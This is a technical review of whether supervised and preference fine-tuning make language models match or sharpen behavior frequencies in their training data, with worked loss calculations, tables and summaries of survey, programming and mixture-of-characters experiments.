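# Whether fine-tuned language models reproduce or sharpen the behavior frequencies in their training data

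## What it means to match or sharpen a frequency

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a language model to respond in a particular way. The model has already learned from a very large body of general text, and developers fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, which are seldom consistent in every respect. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 questions with answers, where 700 of the answers hedge with a phrase such as "this may depend on your circumstances" and 300 don't hedge. A reviewer reading the answers one at a time would accept all of them. How often will a model trained on this dataset hedge?

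The *data rate* is the share of training responses that show a behavior, here 70 percent. The *behavior rate* is the share of the trained model's responses that show it on a stated set of prompts. Researchers have defended three views of how the two relate. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that training on example responses brings the model's frequencies to those of the data, provided there is enough data. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that, at the optimum of the usual methods, training on judgments of which response is better turns a majority into near-certainty. The third view is that the data rate alone may not determine the behavior rate. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) changed a model's responses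 from a mixture of two languages to only one without changing the ratio in the data.

### Where a model's rate comes from

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats a model as a probability distribution over responses. Sampling means drawing a token at random according to the next-token probabilities, appending it, and repeating until the response ends. A temperature setting can increase or reduce the differences between these probabilities before each draw. The numbers below assume a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

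The behavior rate for one prompt is the total probability of the responses that hedge. If a user asks a model with a 70 percent rate the same question 100 times, it will hedge 70 times, give or take nine, so 100 samples are too few to reliably distinguish a rate of 70 percent from one of 75 percent.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model a prompt and an example response, and adjusts the model to raise the probability of each token in that response. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* that at every position the training target puts probability 1 on the token that appears and 0 on every other token, even where several continuations would do. The frequency of a behavior therefore appears only across examples. If 700 of 1,000 example responses hedge and 300 don't, cross-entropy, the quantity that SFT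 minimizes, is lowest when the model hedges with a probability of 70 percent.

In preference fine-tuning, raters compare two whole responses to a prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to those choices and train the language model to produce responses with high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the choices directly, without a separate reward model. Both methods use a penalty to keep the trained model close to the reference model, the version from which training started. The closest equivalent to a data rate is the share of comparisons that the hedged answer wins, which is not quite the same as the share of examples that hedge.

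### Measuring the gap

*Matching* means that the behavior rate equals the data rate. *Sharpening* means that the behavior rate lies further toward 0 or 100 percent, on the same side of one half. Odds give a convenient yardstick for how much sharpening there is. A data rate of 70 percent corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, and the *sharpening exponent* k is the power that turns the data's odds into the model's:

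model odds = (data odds)^k, so k = ln(model odds) / ln(data odds)

When the exponent k is 1, the model matches the frequency in its training data. When k is 2, the odds become 5.44, a rate of 84.5 percent. When k is 10, they become about 4,784, a rate of 99.98 percent. When k is between 0 and 1, the model's rate is closer to an even split than the rate in the training data.

| Data rate | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
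| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 55.1% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 60.4% | 70% | 84.5% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 98.8% | over 99.9999% |

The exponent k describes one result, and a model with k = 2 at one data rate may have a different k at another. The exponent also can't account for a shift away from 50 percent, where the odds are 1 and every power of 1 is 1. If a model trained on an even split produces one behavior 60 percent of the time, the shift has some other cause, perhaps a tendency the model had before fine-tuning.

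The literature also uses "sharpening" for an operation on individual responses, which can make a model's most common behavior less common. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sharpen a distribution by raising each output's probability to a power, which makes likely outputs even more likely. Suppose that hedged answers come in seven wordings, each with probability 10 percent, while the flat answer has a single wording with probability 30 percent. Squaring gives each hedged wording a weight of 0.01, or 0.07 in total, against 0.09 for the flat answer. After renormalization, the model hedges 44 percent of the time, down from 70. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) notes that as the power grows, such a distribution concentrates on the single most likely completion, which in this example is the flat answer. The exponent k avoids this problem because it applies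 to the behavior as a whole, regardless of how many wordings it has.

When there are more than two possible responses, excessive concentration is usually called *mode collapse*, in which the model puts most of its probability on one or a few responses while the comparison distribution has many. *Over-dispersion* is the opposite error. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality in which four options have 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent support. A model that gives the leading option 99 percent has collapsed, and one that gives each option 25 percent is over-dispersed.

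Skobelev and colleagues measure this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt coincide. For the survey, it is 0.55² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.375. They divide the model's collision probability by the target's to get a ratio R, where R above 1 indicates mode collapse and R below 1 indicates over-dispersion. In the example, the collapsed model has an R of about 2.6 and the uniform model has an R of 0.67. R measures only the amount of variety, so a model that hedged 30 percent of the time after training on data in which 70 percent of responses hedged would still have an R of exactly 1.

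### Variety compared with what?

Comparing a fine-tuned model's variety with that of its base model (the model before fine-tuning) doesn't show whether it matches its fine-tuning data. Suppose 70 percent of the responses in the fine-tuning data hedge. If the base model hedged 50 percent of the time and the trained model hedges 70 percent, the trained model is less varied than the base model but matches the data exactly. If the base model hedged 95 percent of the time and the trained model hedges 80 percent, the trained model is more varied than the base model but has sharpened the frequency in the data, with k of about 1.6.

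Much of the evidence for "diversity loss" compares fine-tuned models with their base model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, report the output variety of successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model, as a share of the base model's. One branch was trained on responses written by only two other models, so a large drop in variety could be faithful copying of narrow data. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, call the erosion of what the base model knew "forgetting" and the failure to pick up rare patterns in the fine-tuning data "ignorance", and only the second counts against matching.

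### Two datasets that both hedge 70 percent of the time

In dataset A, questions of every kind get a hedged answer 70 percent of the time, at random. In dataset B, 70 percent of the questions are medical and always get hedged answers, and the rest are about cooking and never do. Both have a data rate of 70 percent, and a model that learned either one perfectly would hedge 70 percent of the time on a similar set of questions.

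That figure is the *pooled rate*, an average over all prompts. The *per-prompt rate* comes from sampling repeatedly on one prompt, and it differs between the two models. The model from dataset A hedges 70 percent of the time on any question, while the model from dataset B always hedges on medical questions and never on others. If only a fifth of the questions are medical, B's pooled rate falls to 20 percent and A's stays at 70. Sharpening with k = 10 on each prompt raises A's rate to 99.98 percent but leaves B's unchanged, because B's per-prompt rates are already 0 or 100 percent.

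In mixed cases, the pooled rate can mislead. Suppose half the prompts always get a hedge and the other half get one 40 percent of the time, for a pooled rate of 70 percent again. Sharpening each prompt's rate with k = 10 leaves the first half at 100 percent and lowers the second half to 1.7 percent, so the pooled rate falls to 51 percent. Someone who looked only at the pooled rate would conclude that the model had moved toward an even split, when it had actually almost stopped hedging on the second half and still always hedged on the first.

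Real models seem to lie somewhere between A and B. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, 876 harmful requests 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The model refused 83.1 percent of the time overall. If it had refused each request at that same rate, only about 2.5 percent of requests would have drawn a refusal all 20 times. Instead, 68 percent got the same decision every time, and the other 32 percent flipped at least once. The unstable requests cluster by subject. Nearly nine in ten of the copyright-related requests had fewer than 16 of the 20 decisions in agreement, while none of the 15 about self-harm did. The exact share that flipped depends on the grader, and using a different model as judge put it at 27 percent, but no plausible grading error would make a uniform 83 percent rate fit these results.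 The refusal rate in Llama's training data is not public, so the results show how an overall rate can vary across requests, but not whether the model matched its training data.

The language experiment by Tan and colleagues comes closer to a direct comparison of A and B. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on math questions with half the responses in Spanish and half in French, and nothing in the prompt to indicate which. On unrelated chat prompts, the model then used Spanish about 60 percent of the time and French about 40 percent, a lean that k cannot express. Next they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half of the training examples only. The training responses were still evenly split, but without that instruction the trained model now answered in French and never in Spanish. When they gave the French half the equivalent instruction instead, the model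 answered in Spanish and never in French. These results look like extreme sharpening relative to the pooled ratio, but they are close to matching the training examples that lacked an instruction, all of which were in the language the model used.

### Guessing a 70/30 event

Psychologists have long studied a similar situation in people using probability-learning tasks, in which a participant predicts on each trial which of two events will happen, and one of them happens at random 70 percent of the time. *Probability matching* means predicting the more likely event on about 70 percent of trials. Matching is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022, *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*), whereas always predicting the more likely event is right 70 percent of the time. No mixed strategy does better than that, because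 someone who predicts the more likely event on a share q of trials is right with probability 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q = 1.

People often match anyway. In *To maximize or randomize?*, Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021) found strong evidence of matching with real money at stake. Saldana and colleagues found more mixed results. After 240 trials of the two-option task, five of 20 participants always or almost always chose the likelier option, six chose it between 70 and 100 percent of the time, and nine matched or chose more or less at random. With three options, 12 of 20 chose the likeliest one. Psychologists say the in-between group "over-match". In the terms used for models, that group sharpened with a moderate k, and those who always chose the likelier option had an effectively infinite k.

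Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017) report in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* that there is no consensus on why people match. They stress that the term describes average behavior, not a strategy. A player who predicts whatever happened on the last trial will match perfectly with no notion of a rate. One who follows the majority of the last three outcomes will choose the likelier event 78.4 percent of the time, or k of about 1.5. So we can infer fairly little from a measured rate, in people or in models, about the process behind it.

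Matching is a poor policy in this task because the task rewards correct guesses. Suppose the player instead had to state a probability, and the penalty was larger the lower the probability they had given to the actual outcome. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, the player would do best to state exactly 70 percent. Cross-entropy loss penalizes a model in the same way, based on the probability it gave to the example response. Preference fine-tuning rewards the response itself, much as the guessing task rewards the guess, and only the penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps the model from always choosing the preferred response.

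## The case that supervised fine-tuning reproduces the data's frequencies

The argument for matching starts from the loss. Suppose a share p of the example responses hedge, and the model hedges with probability q. Leaving the wording of the responses aside, each hedged example costs the model −ln q and each unhedged one costs −ln(1 − q), so the expected loss per example is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

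The slope of this function is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. Training that follows the slope downhill raises a hedging rate that is too low and lowers one that is too high. The only resting point is q = p. Anywhere else, the model pays an excess of

L(q) − L(p) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(p‖q), a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two are identical. The rest of the loss, L(p), comes from randomness in the data, so no model can have a loss below L(p).

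For a data rate of 70 percent, the numbers are:

| Model's rate q | Expected loss | Excess over the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.617 | 0.006 |
| 84.5% (k = 2) | 0.677 | 0.066 |
| 97% | 1.073 | 0.462 |
| 99% | 1.389 | 0.778 |

When 70 percent of the training examples are hedged, a model that hedges 99 percent of the time has a higher expected loss than one that hedges half the time. Compared with a model that hedges 70 percent of the time, it has 0.35 less loss on each hedged example but 3.40 more on each unhedged one. Favoring the more common behavior is therefore not enough for a low cross-entropy, and strong sharpening raises it considerably.

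In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The logarithmic score, on which cross-entropy is based, is strictly proper.

The table also shows that the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. A model that hedges 75 percent of the time instead of 70 has a loss only 0.006 above the minimum, which is tiny compared with the loss on the wording of a typical response. The loss is therefore a much stronger reason to rule out a drift from 70 to 99 percent than one from 70 to 75.

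### From tokens to behaviors

The loss is computed on tokens and has no term for hedging. A model that reproduced the full distribution over responses would also reproduce the rate of every behavior, but no real model matches the full distribution. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an argument that relies on a much weaker assumption.

Suppose a model hedges 90 percent of the time after training on data in which 70 percent of responses hedge. Multiplying the probability of every hedged response by 7/9 and that of every other response by 3 would bring the rate to 70 percent without changing the relative likelihood of different wordings within each group. The model's expected loss would fall by KL(0.7‖0.9), or 0.154 nats, however badly it models everything else. Training that left the rate at 90 percent would therefore have missed a simple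 way to reduce the loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version of this. They group responses by meaning and call the probability of a model's most likely group its confidence. The model is calibrated if, among prompts where its confidence is 70 percent, the true response falls in that group 70 percent of the time. They show that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of the top group's probability, based on the confidence alone, would lower the loss on new data. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that cross-entropy training finds any such adjustment that is easy for the model to learn.

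How easily a model can shift the frequency of a behavior depends on the behavior. To shift its hedging rate, the model has to change the probabilities of its first tokens, so before it writes anything it needs some internal estimate of how likely it is to end up hedging. Such an estimate seems plausible for refusals and for hedges that open a response, but less so for a conclusion that the model reaches only after a page of reasoning.

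The experiments fit this pattern. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and checked how often the most common answer was correct. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. On math problems, the same models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step first. The most common answer was almost always right, but only a weak plurality of the samples gave it.

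The researchers compared three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral 7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that also went through DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This is only one lineage, and the test compares a model's confidence with its factual accuracy, not how often it shows a behavior with how often that behavior appears in its training data. The result therefore supports the proposed mechanism more than it establishes that fine-tuned models reproduce their data's frequencies.

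### Does supervised fine-tuning err in a particular direction?

In practice, training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so some error remains. Skobelev and colleagues argue that SFT has no inherent bias toward more or less variety, and that a model trained on too little data may end up either more or less varied than its target, depending on the model and the dataset.

Their reasoning uses the collision ratio R, the model's chance of repeating itself divided by the target's. Imagine training the same model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. Let p now stand for the list of target probabilities, C(p) for the target's collision probability, and b for the difference between the average trained model and the target. Then

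average R = 1 + (variance + ‖b‖² + 2p·b) / C(p)

The variance measures how much the trained models differ from one another, and the squared bias ‖b‖² measures how far their average is from the target. Neither can be negative, so both push R above 1, toward mode collapse. The last term, which the researchers call target–bias alignment, can have either sign. It is positive when the average model puts extra probability on responses that are already common in the target, and negative when it takes probability away from them.

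With a 70 percent data rate, C(p) is 0.58, and three simple cases work out as follows:

| Rates of the trained models | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Average R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half at 60%, half at 80% | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1.03 |
| All at 60% | 0 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.90 |
| All at 80% | 0 | 0.02 | +0.08 | 1.17 |

In the top row, the models hedge 70 percent of the time on average, yet R is above 1 because random differences between training runs count as lost variety, even when nothing systematically favors the majority. An R slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence of sharpening.

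The claim of no built-in direction also needs a slight qualification, because two of the three terms can only push toward concentration. The model becomes over-dispersed only if the alignment term is negative enough to outweigh them, which can easily happen when the model starts out spreading its probability too widely.

Skobelev and colleagues then bound the error by showing that the collision probabilities of model and target differ by at most √KL(p‖q). The proof treats a pair of independent responses as one draw, which doubles the KL divergence, and then applies Pinsker's inequality, which states that the probabilities two distributions assign to any event differ by at most the square root of half their KL divergence. If a model shows a behavior 97 percent of the time and the data rate is 70 percent, the collision gap is 0.36 and the bound is 0.68. If the model's rate is 75 percent, the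 gap is 0.045 and the bound is 0.08. Pinsker's inequality also covers the behavior rate itself, which R does not, and implies that this rate differs from the data rate by at most √(KL/2).

The error in variety must therefore go to zero as the excess loss does. This guarantee is weak for long responses, because the KL divergence adds up over tokens and the bound is uninformative once the total reaches 1. A program of several hundred tokens could exceed 1 with a very small error on each token.

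### Two artificial languages

Skobelev and colleagues needed a target with exactly known probabilities and many repeated training runs to measure the three terms separately. They built two artificial languages in which the next token depends on the previous 16, and for each language they trained 100 small transformers at each of 100 dataset sizes, 20,000 in all.

For one language, the models started from random weights, and before training they spread their probability widely, with an average R of about 0.24. After training on the smallest dataset, 32,000 sequences, they still spread it too widely. At most larger sizes, variance and squared bias dominated, and the models concentrated their probability somewhat too much.

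For the other language, the researchers first trained the models to favor the 32 most common tokens, which gave an average R of about 5.2. After fine-tuning on 500 sequences, R was still about 4.5, and almost all of the excess came from variance between runs. The alignment term was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, and it accounted for at most 31 percent of the gap. The starting point therefore affected how the models changed during training, but it didn't determine the sign of the alignment term afterward. In both languages, more data brought the models closer to the target.

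### Surveys and programs

The tests on human data are closer to the 70 percent question. Skobelev and colleagues used two US opinion surveys, the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES), and data from 22 countries in the World Values Survey (WVS). Each prompt described a respondent's demographic group, asked one survey question and listed the answers by letter. Members of a group disagree, so the same prompt appears in the training data with different answers, which is the situation the matching argument describes.

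The researchers fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then compared the probability each model assigned to each answer with the human answers, for every question and group with at least 60 respondents.

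Another experiment used CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems. Two programs almost never match exactly, so the researchers removed formatting and variable names and measured how similar the programs' structures were. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem at a temperature of 1. The table gives the median R before and after fine-tuning on the full dataset.

| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES | CodeNet |
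| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 | 1.035 → 0.971 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.01 | 0.740 → 0.915 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 | 0.844 → 1.003 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 | 1.637 → 0.974 |

All twelve combinations of model and survey ended within 2 percent of the human level of variety. The full training sets contained about 1.5 million to 4.7 million answers, but with early stopping, every combination stayed within 10 percent of the human level beyond roughly 3,000 examples.

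Because R measures only the amount of variety, the researchers also measured the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move from one answer to another for the model to match the humans. For a yes-or-no question, this is the gap between the model's rate of answering yes and the humans' rate. The median distance was 32 to 76 percentage points before fine-tuning, depending on the model and survey, and 6 to 11 points after it. Some of the remaining distance is probably noise in the human figures, since a 70 percent share among 60 respondents has a standard error of about 6 points. I give this result more weight than the ratios as evidence of matching, because it compares the frequencies themselves.

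The human figures in that comparison include respondents whose answers were in the training data. For respondents held out of training, the median R was slightly worse, between 1.01 and 1.05. The questions and demographic groups were the same as in training, though, so the test covers new people but not new kinds of prompt.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset could move a model further from the human level of variety. Qwen3.5 2B started almost exactly at that level on the GSS, but its R rose to 2.22 at one of the smaller dataset sizes before more data brought it back to 0.99. A developer who fine-tuned this model on only a few hundred answers might reasonably have concluded that SFT causes mode collapse.

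The CodeNet results are less clear. R moved closer to 1 for all four models, from above for some and from below for others, but for Gemma 2 it only went from slightly above 1 to slightly below. R also leaves out programs that don't parse. Only 13.5 percent of Qwen3.5 4B's programs parsed before fine-tuning, compared with 89.7 percent afterward, so its starting R describes a small and probably unusual subset of its output.

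### Alice and Bob

Survey answers are single letters, but *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) tests whether SFT also preserves the proportions of entire patterns of behavior. It also tests how subsequent reinforcement learning affects those proportions.

One experiment used multiple-choice science questions, each preceded by the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", with responses written for two characters. Alice gives her name, answers correctly on A questions and refuses on B questions. Bob gives his name and does the reverse. The training set had 1,500 transcripts from 375 questions, with equal numbers for Alice and Bob under each label. After supervised fine-tuning on this set, Gemma 3 1B chose each name with a probability near 50 percent, averaged over five training runs.

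An even split can't reveal sharpening, so a second, uneven mixture is more informative. Its characters differed in the latest year for which they would answer questions. The character that stopped at 2024 supplied 80 percent of the transcripts, the one that stopped at 2025 supplied 15 percent, and the one that stopped at 2026 supplied 5 percent. After SFT, the model chose the 2024 character 78 percent of the time. That corresponds to k of about 0.91, which is very close to matching and, if anything, slightly too varied.

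A third mixture, in which half the transcripts reasoned in English and half in Chinese, came out less evenly. The trained model, Gemma 4 E4B, reasoned in Chinese on 40 percent of A questions and 42 percent of B questions. The standard deviations across three runs were 5 and 9 points, so the shortfall in Chinese may reflect a mild preference for English left over from earlier training, or may be partly chance. Barzdukas and colleagues also report having to revise how they produced the reasoning before SFT reliably gave the mixture they wanted.

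Reinforcement learning on the Alice-and-Bob model, using only A questions and rewarding only correct answers, raised Alice's share to practically 100 percent. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40 to 63 percent. B questions were the same questions under a different label, but accuracy on them fell from 40 percent to zero because Alice refuses them. Training on B questions instead reversed these results, with Bob becoming dominant. Three other models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

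The researchers explain this with a simple model in which training changes only the weights of fixed characters. If character i has weight wᵢ and average reward rᵢ, and the mixture has average reward r̄, then the score that determines the character's weight changes at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). Scores rise for characters with above-average reward, and as the average rises, more characters fall below it. The researchers prove that the weight of every character without the highest reward goes to zero, however large it was at the start.

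The reward therefore determines which character dominates, even if another character was more common in the data. In the experiment with years, the 2025 character made up 15 percent of the data but 81 percent of the model's responses after reinforcement learning on questions from 2025. Another round on questions from 2026 raised the 2026 character, which made up only 5 percent of the original data, to 96 percent. In a larger version with 20 characters, training on three of six labels raised the one character that answered all three to nearly 100 percent.

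Initial frequency matters when characters earn equal reward. Both the 2025 and the 2026 characters answer questions from 2025 correctly, so the first round gave neither an advantage in reward, and the one with the larger initial share won. The simple model also predicts that, among characters with equally high reward, the ratio of the more common to the less common keeps growing.

These results fit the loss argument well. The same model approximately matched the data's mixture after training with cross-entropy and stopped matching it after training with a reward. But the setting is artificial because a fixed phrase in each response identifies its character. The model can therefore match the data by getting the probability of one or two tokens right, whereas a tendency to hedge or agree can show up in many more ways.

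### Mislabeled dogs

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, found that image classifiers can reproduce the frequency of errors in their training labels. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When 30 percent of the dogs in the training set were labeled "cat", a network trained until it fit every training label also labeled roughly 30 percent of new dogs as cats. It made few extra mistakes on other classes. Nakkiran and Bansal named this *distributional generalization* because the whole pattern of outputs, not just the average accuracy, carries over to new images.

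In another experiment, the share of wrong labels for one class varied from 0 to 100 percent. The error rate on new images rose roughly in line with that share, much as people's guesses track frequencies in probability matching. A classifier that always chose the most likely label would have ignored the wrong labels until they made up half the labels for that class, then predicted them every time.

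Nakkiran and Bansal explain why their result isn't further evidence for the cross-entropy argument. Their classifiers output one label per image, not a probability, and a well-calibrated network that always output its most likely label would label every dog a dog. They also found the effect in decision trees and other methods that don't use a strictly proper loss.

The researchers suspect that the classifiers behave somewhat like a nearest-neighbor rule, which gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. If 30 percent of the dogs in the training data are mislabeled, a new dog's nearest neighbor will have the wrong label about 30 percent of the time. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, the nearest-neighbor rule reproduces label frequencies in this way. Taking a vote among several neighbors, or among several networks, stops the frequencies from being reproduced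 and moves the output toward the majority label, much as following recent majorities does in the guessing task.

The 30 percent is therefore a rate across photographs. A given network labels any one photograph the same way every time, so its rate for that photograph is either 0 or 100 percent. The match also depended on fitting the training labels completely. Networks whose training was stopped early had not yet learned the wrong labels and made fewer such errors on new images. A weaker type of network, which couldn't reliably tell cats from dogs, also made errors outside the mislabeled class.

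### What the argument assumes

The loss argument concerns expected loss over all the data that could have appeared, but training minimizes loss on the training examples. According to *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), the main condition for calibration is that simple adjustments to the model's predictions can't noticeably reduce its loss on new data. Older image classifiers fit small datasets perfectly, so their low training loss didn't guarantee that they met this condition. For models trained on massive datasets, training loss and test loss are effectively the same.

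Fine-tuning often makes several passes over a few thousand examples. If each question appears only once and 70 percent of the answers hedge, a model minimizes its training loss by memorizing which questions got a hedge, rather than by hedging 70 percent of the time on each. Suppose it then treats new questions like the most similar ones in its training data, hedging with a probability of 99 percent on 70 percent of them and 1 percent on the rest. Its pooled rate is 69.6 percent, almost a perfect match. But if the hedges in the data were random, its hedging rate is wrong on every new question, and its expected loss on those questions is 1.94, more than three times the minimum of 0.611.

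Even with plenty of data, training has to get near the optimum to match the data's frequencies. The loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so the last few percentage points of error are the hardest to remove. In a coin-flip experiment, which is about as simple as a task can be, SFT overshot the frequency in its data. Developers who need an exact rate may have to train for it explicitly.

For a model to reproduce the data's frequencies, new prompts must also resemble the training prompts. Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem applies to the distribution of prompts on which the loss is near its minimum, and the survey models answered questions they had seen in training. The loss does not directly constrain a model's behavior on prompts unlike any in the data. In the Spanish and French experiment, for example, a model trained on an even split of the two languages used only one of them when the prompt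 lacked the instruction used in training.

Finally, the argument is about the model's probabilities, but users see samples. Sample frequencies match those probabilities at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, a model that gives a one-token choice a probability of 70 percent makes that choice every time. Barzdukas and colleagues saw this effect in their results. Alice's share had roughly doubled during reinforcement learning, so accuracy on A questions should have doubled too, but it rose only from 40 to 63 percent. They traced this to measuring accuracy at a temperature of 0, which magnified small imbalances in the original mixture. In preliminary runs at a temperature of 1, accuracy rose from 30 to 60 percent.

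## The case that preference fine-tuning turns a majority into near-certainty

Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer a hedged answer to an unhedged answer to the same question. Slocum and colleagues argue that preference fine-tuning turns this kind of majority into near-certainty.

RLHF usually converts the raters' choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score and assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap Δ between their scores:

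P(hedged beats unhedged) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

If the hedged answer wins a share p of the comparisons, the gap must be

Δ = ln(p / (1 − p))

A win rate of 50 percent gives a gap of 0, and 70 percent gives 0.847.

Training then maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the reference model hedges with probability h and the trained model with probability q, the quantity to maximize is, up to a constant,

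qΔ − β [q ln(q/h) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − h))]

The part in brackets is the KL divergence between the two models, and β is its weight. Setting the slope to zero gives

ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln(h / (1 − h)) + Δ/β

Substituting the gap from the Bradley–Terry model gives

q / (1 − q) = h / (1 − h) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

For any number of responses, the optimal probability of a response y is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model and r(y) is its reward. Slocum and colleagues write the two-response case as π_ref(y) · p^(1/β), which is the same as the formula above.

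If the reference model hedges half the time, the sharpening exponent k, measured against the win rate, is 1/β. Slocum and colleagues say β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1, so k is between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the model hedges at the optimum.

| Win rate of the hedged answer | Reference model's rate | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 50% | 51% | 52.0% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
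| 51% | 30% | 30.8% | 31.7% | 39.0% | 95.9% |
| 70% | 50% | 70% | 84.5% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 99.95% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 84.5% | 92.7% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The reference model matters a lot when β is large. If it hedges in 30 percent of responses, a 70 percent preference for hedging only raises that rate to 50 percent at β = 1. At β = 0.5 the rate rises to exactly 70 percent, a coincidence that someone could easily mistake for the model matching the preference data. At β = 0.1 the starting rate hardly matters, and the trained model would end up at 50 percent only if the reference model hedged as rarely as about once in 4,800 responses.

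The bottom row is perhaps the most realistic. A developer might run SFT on data in which 70 percent of responses hedge, get a model that hedges at the same rate, and then collect comparisons in which hedged answers win 70 percent of the time. The odds in favor of hedging from the two stages multiply, so the model sharpens even at β = 1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the optimum reproduces the reward model's preferences only if β is 1 and the reference model is uniform over the responses, which no real language model is.

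The penalty has little effect at β = 0.1 because it is much smaller than the gain in reward. Going from hedging half the time to always hedging adds 0.42 to the expected reward (half of 0.847). The KL divergence for that change is ln 2, or 0.69, so the penalty is only 0.07. At β = 1, the penalty would exceed the gain, and hedging 70 percent of the time would give the highest expected reward after subtracting the penalty.

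*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same optimum. The exponential is never zero, so every response the reference model can produce keeps some probability, which the paper describes as avoiding mode collapse. This rules out a strictly deterministic model, but in the example with β = 0.1 and an evenly split reference model, the unhedged answer keeps a probability of only 0.02 percent, so few users would ever see it.

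Majorities of about this size are common in preference data. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37 percent disagreement rate between raters for HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset. If raters disagreed equally often on every comparison, the split on each would be about 75 to 25. They say much of the disagreement is probably random error, in which case sharpening works like a majority vote and may improve the model. Sharpening does harm when the minority had a real reason for its choice.

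### A win rate is not a share of chosen responses

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that only mixed pairs, where one response has the behavior and the other lacks it, can create a reward gap between the two kinds of response. A developer who counts hedges among the chosen responses in a preference dataset therefore isn't measuring the win rate in the formula.

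The table shows three possible datasets of 1,000 comparisons. In each, 70 percent of the chosen responses hedge. The last column gives how often the optimal model hedges at β = 0.1, assuming that the reference model hedges half the time and that only hedging affects the reward.

| Both hedge | Neither hedges | Mixed, hedge wins | Mixed, hedge loses | Win rate | Model's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
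| 0 | 0 | 700 | 300 | 70% | 99.98% |
| 600 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 680 | 220 | 20 | 80 | 20% | 0.0001% |

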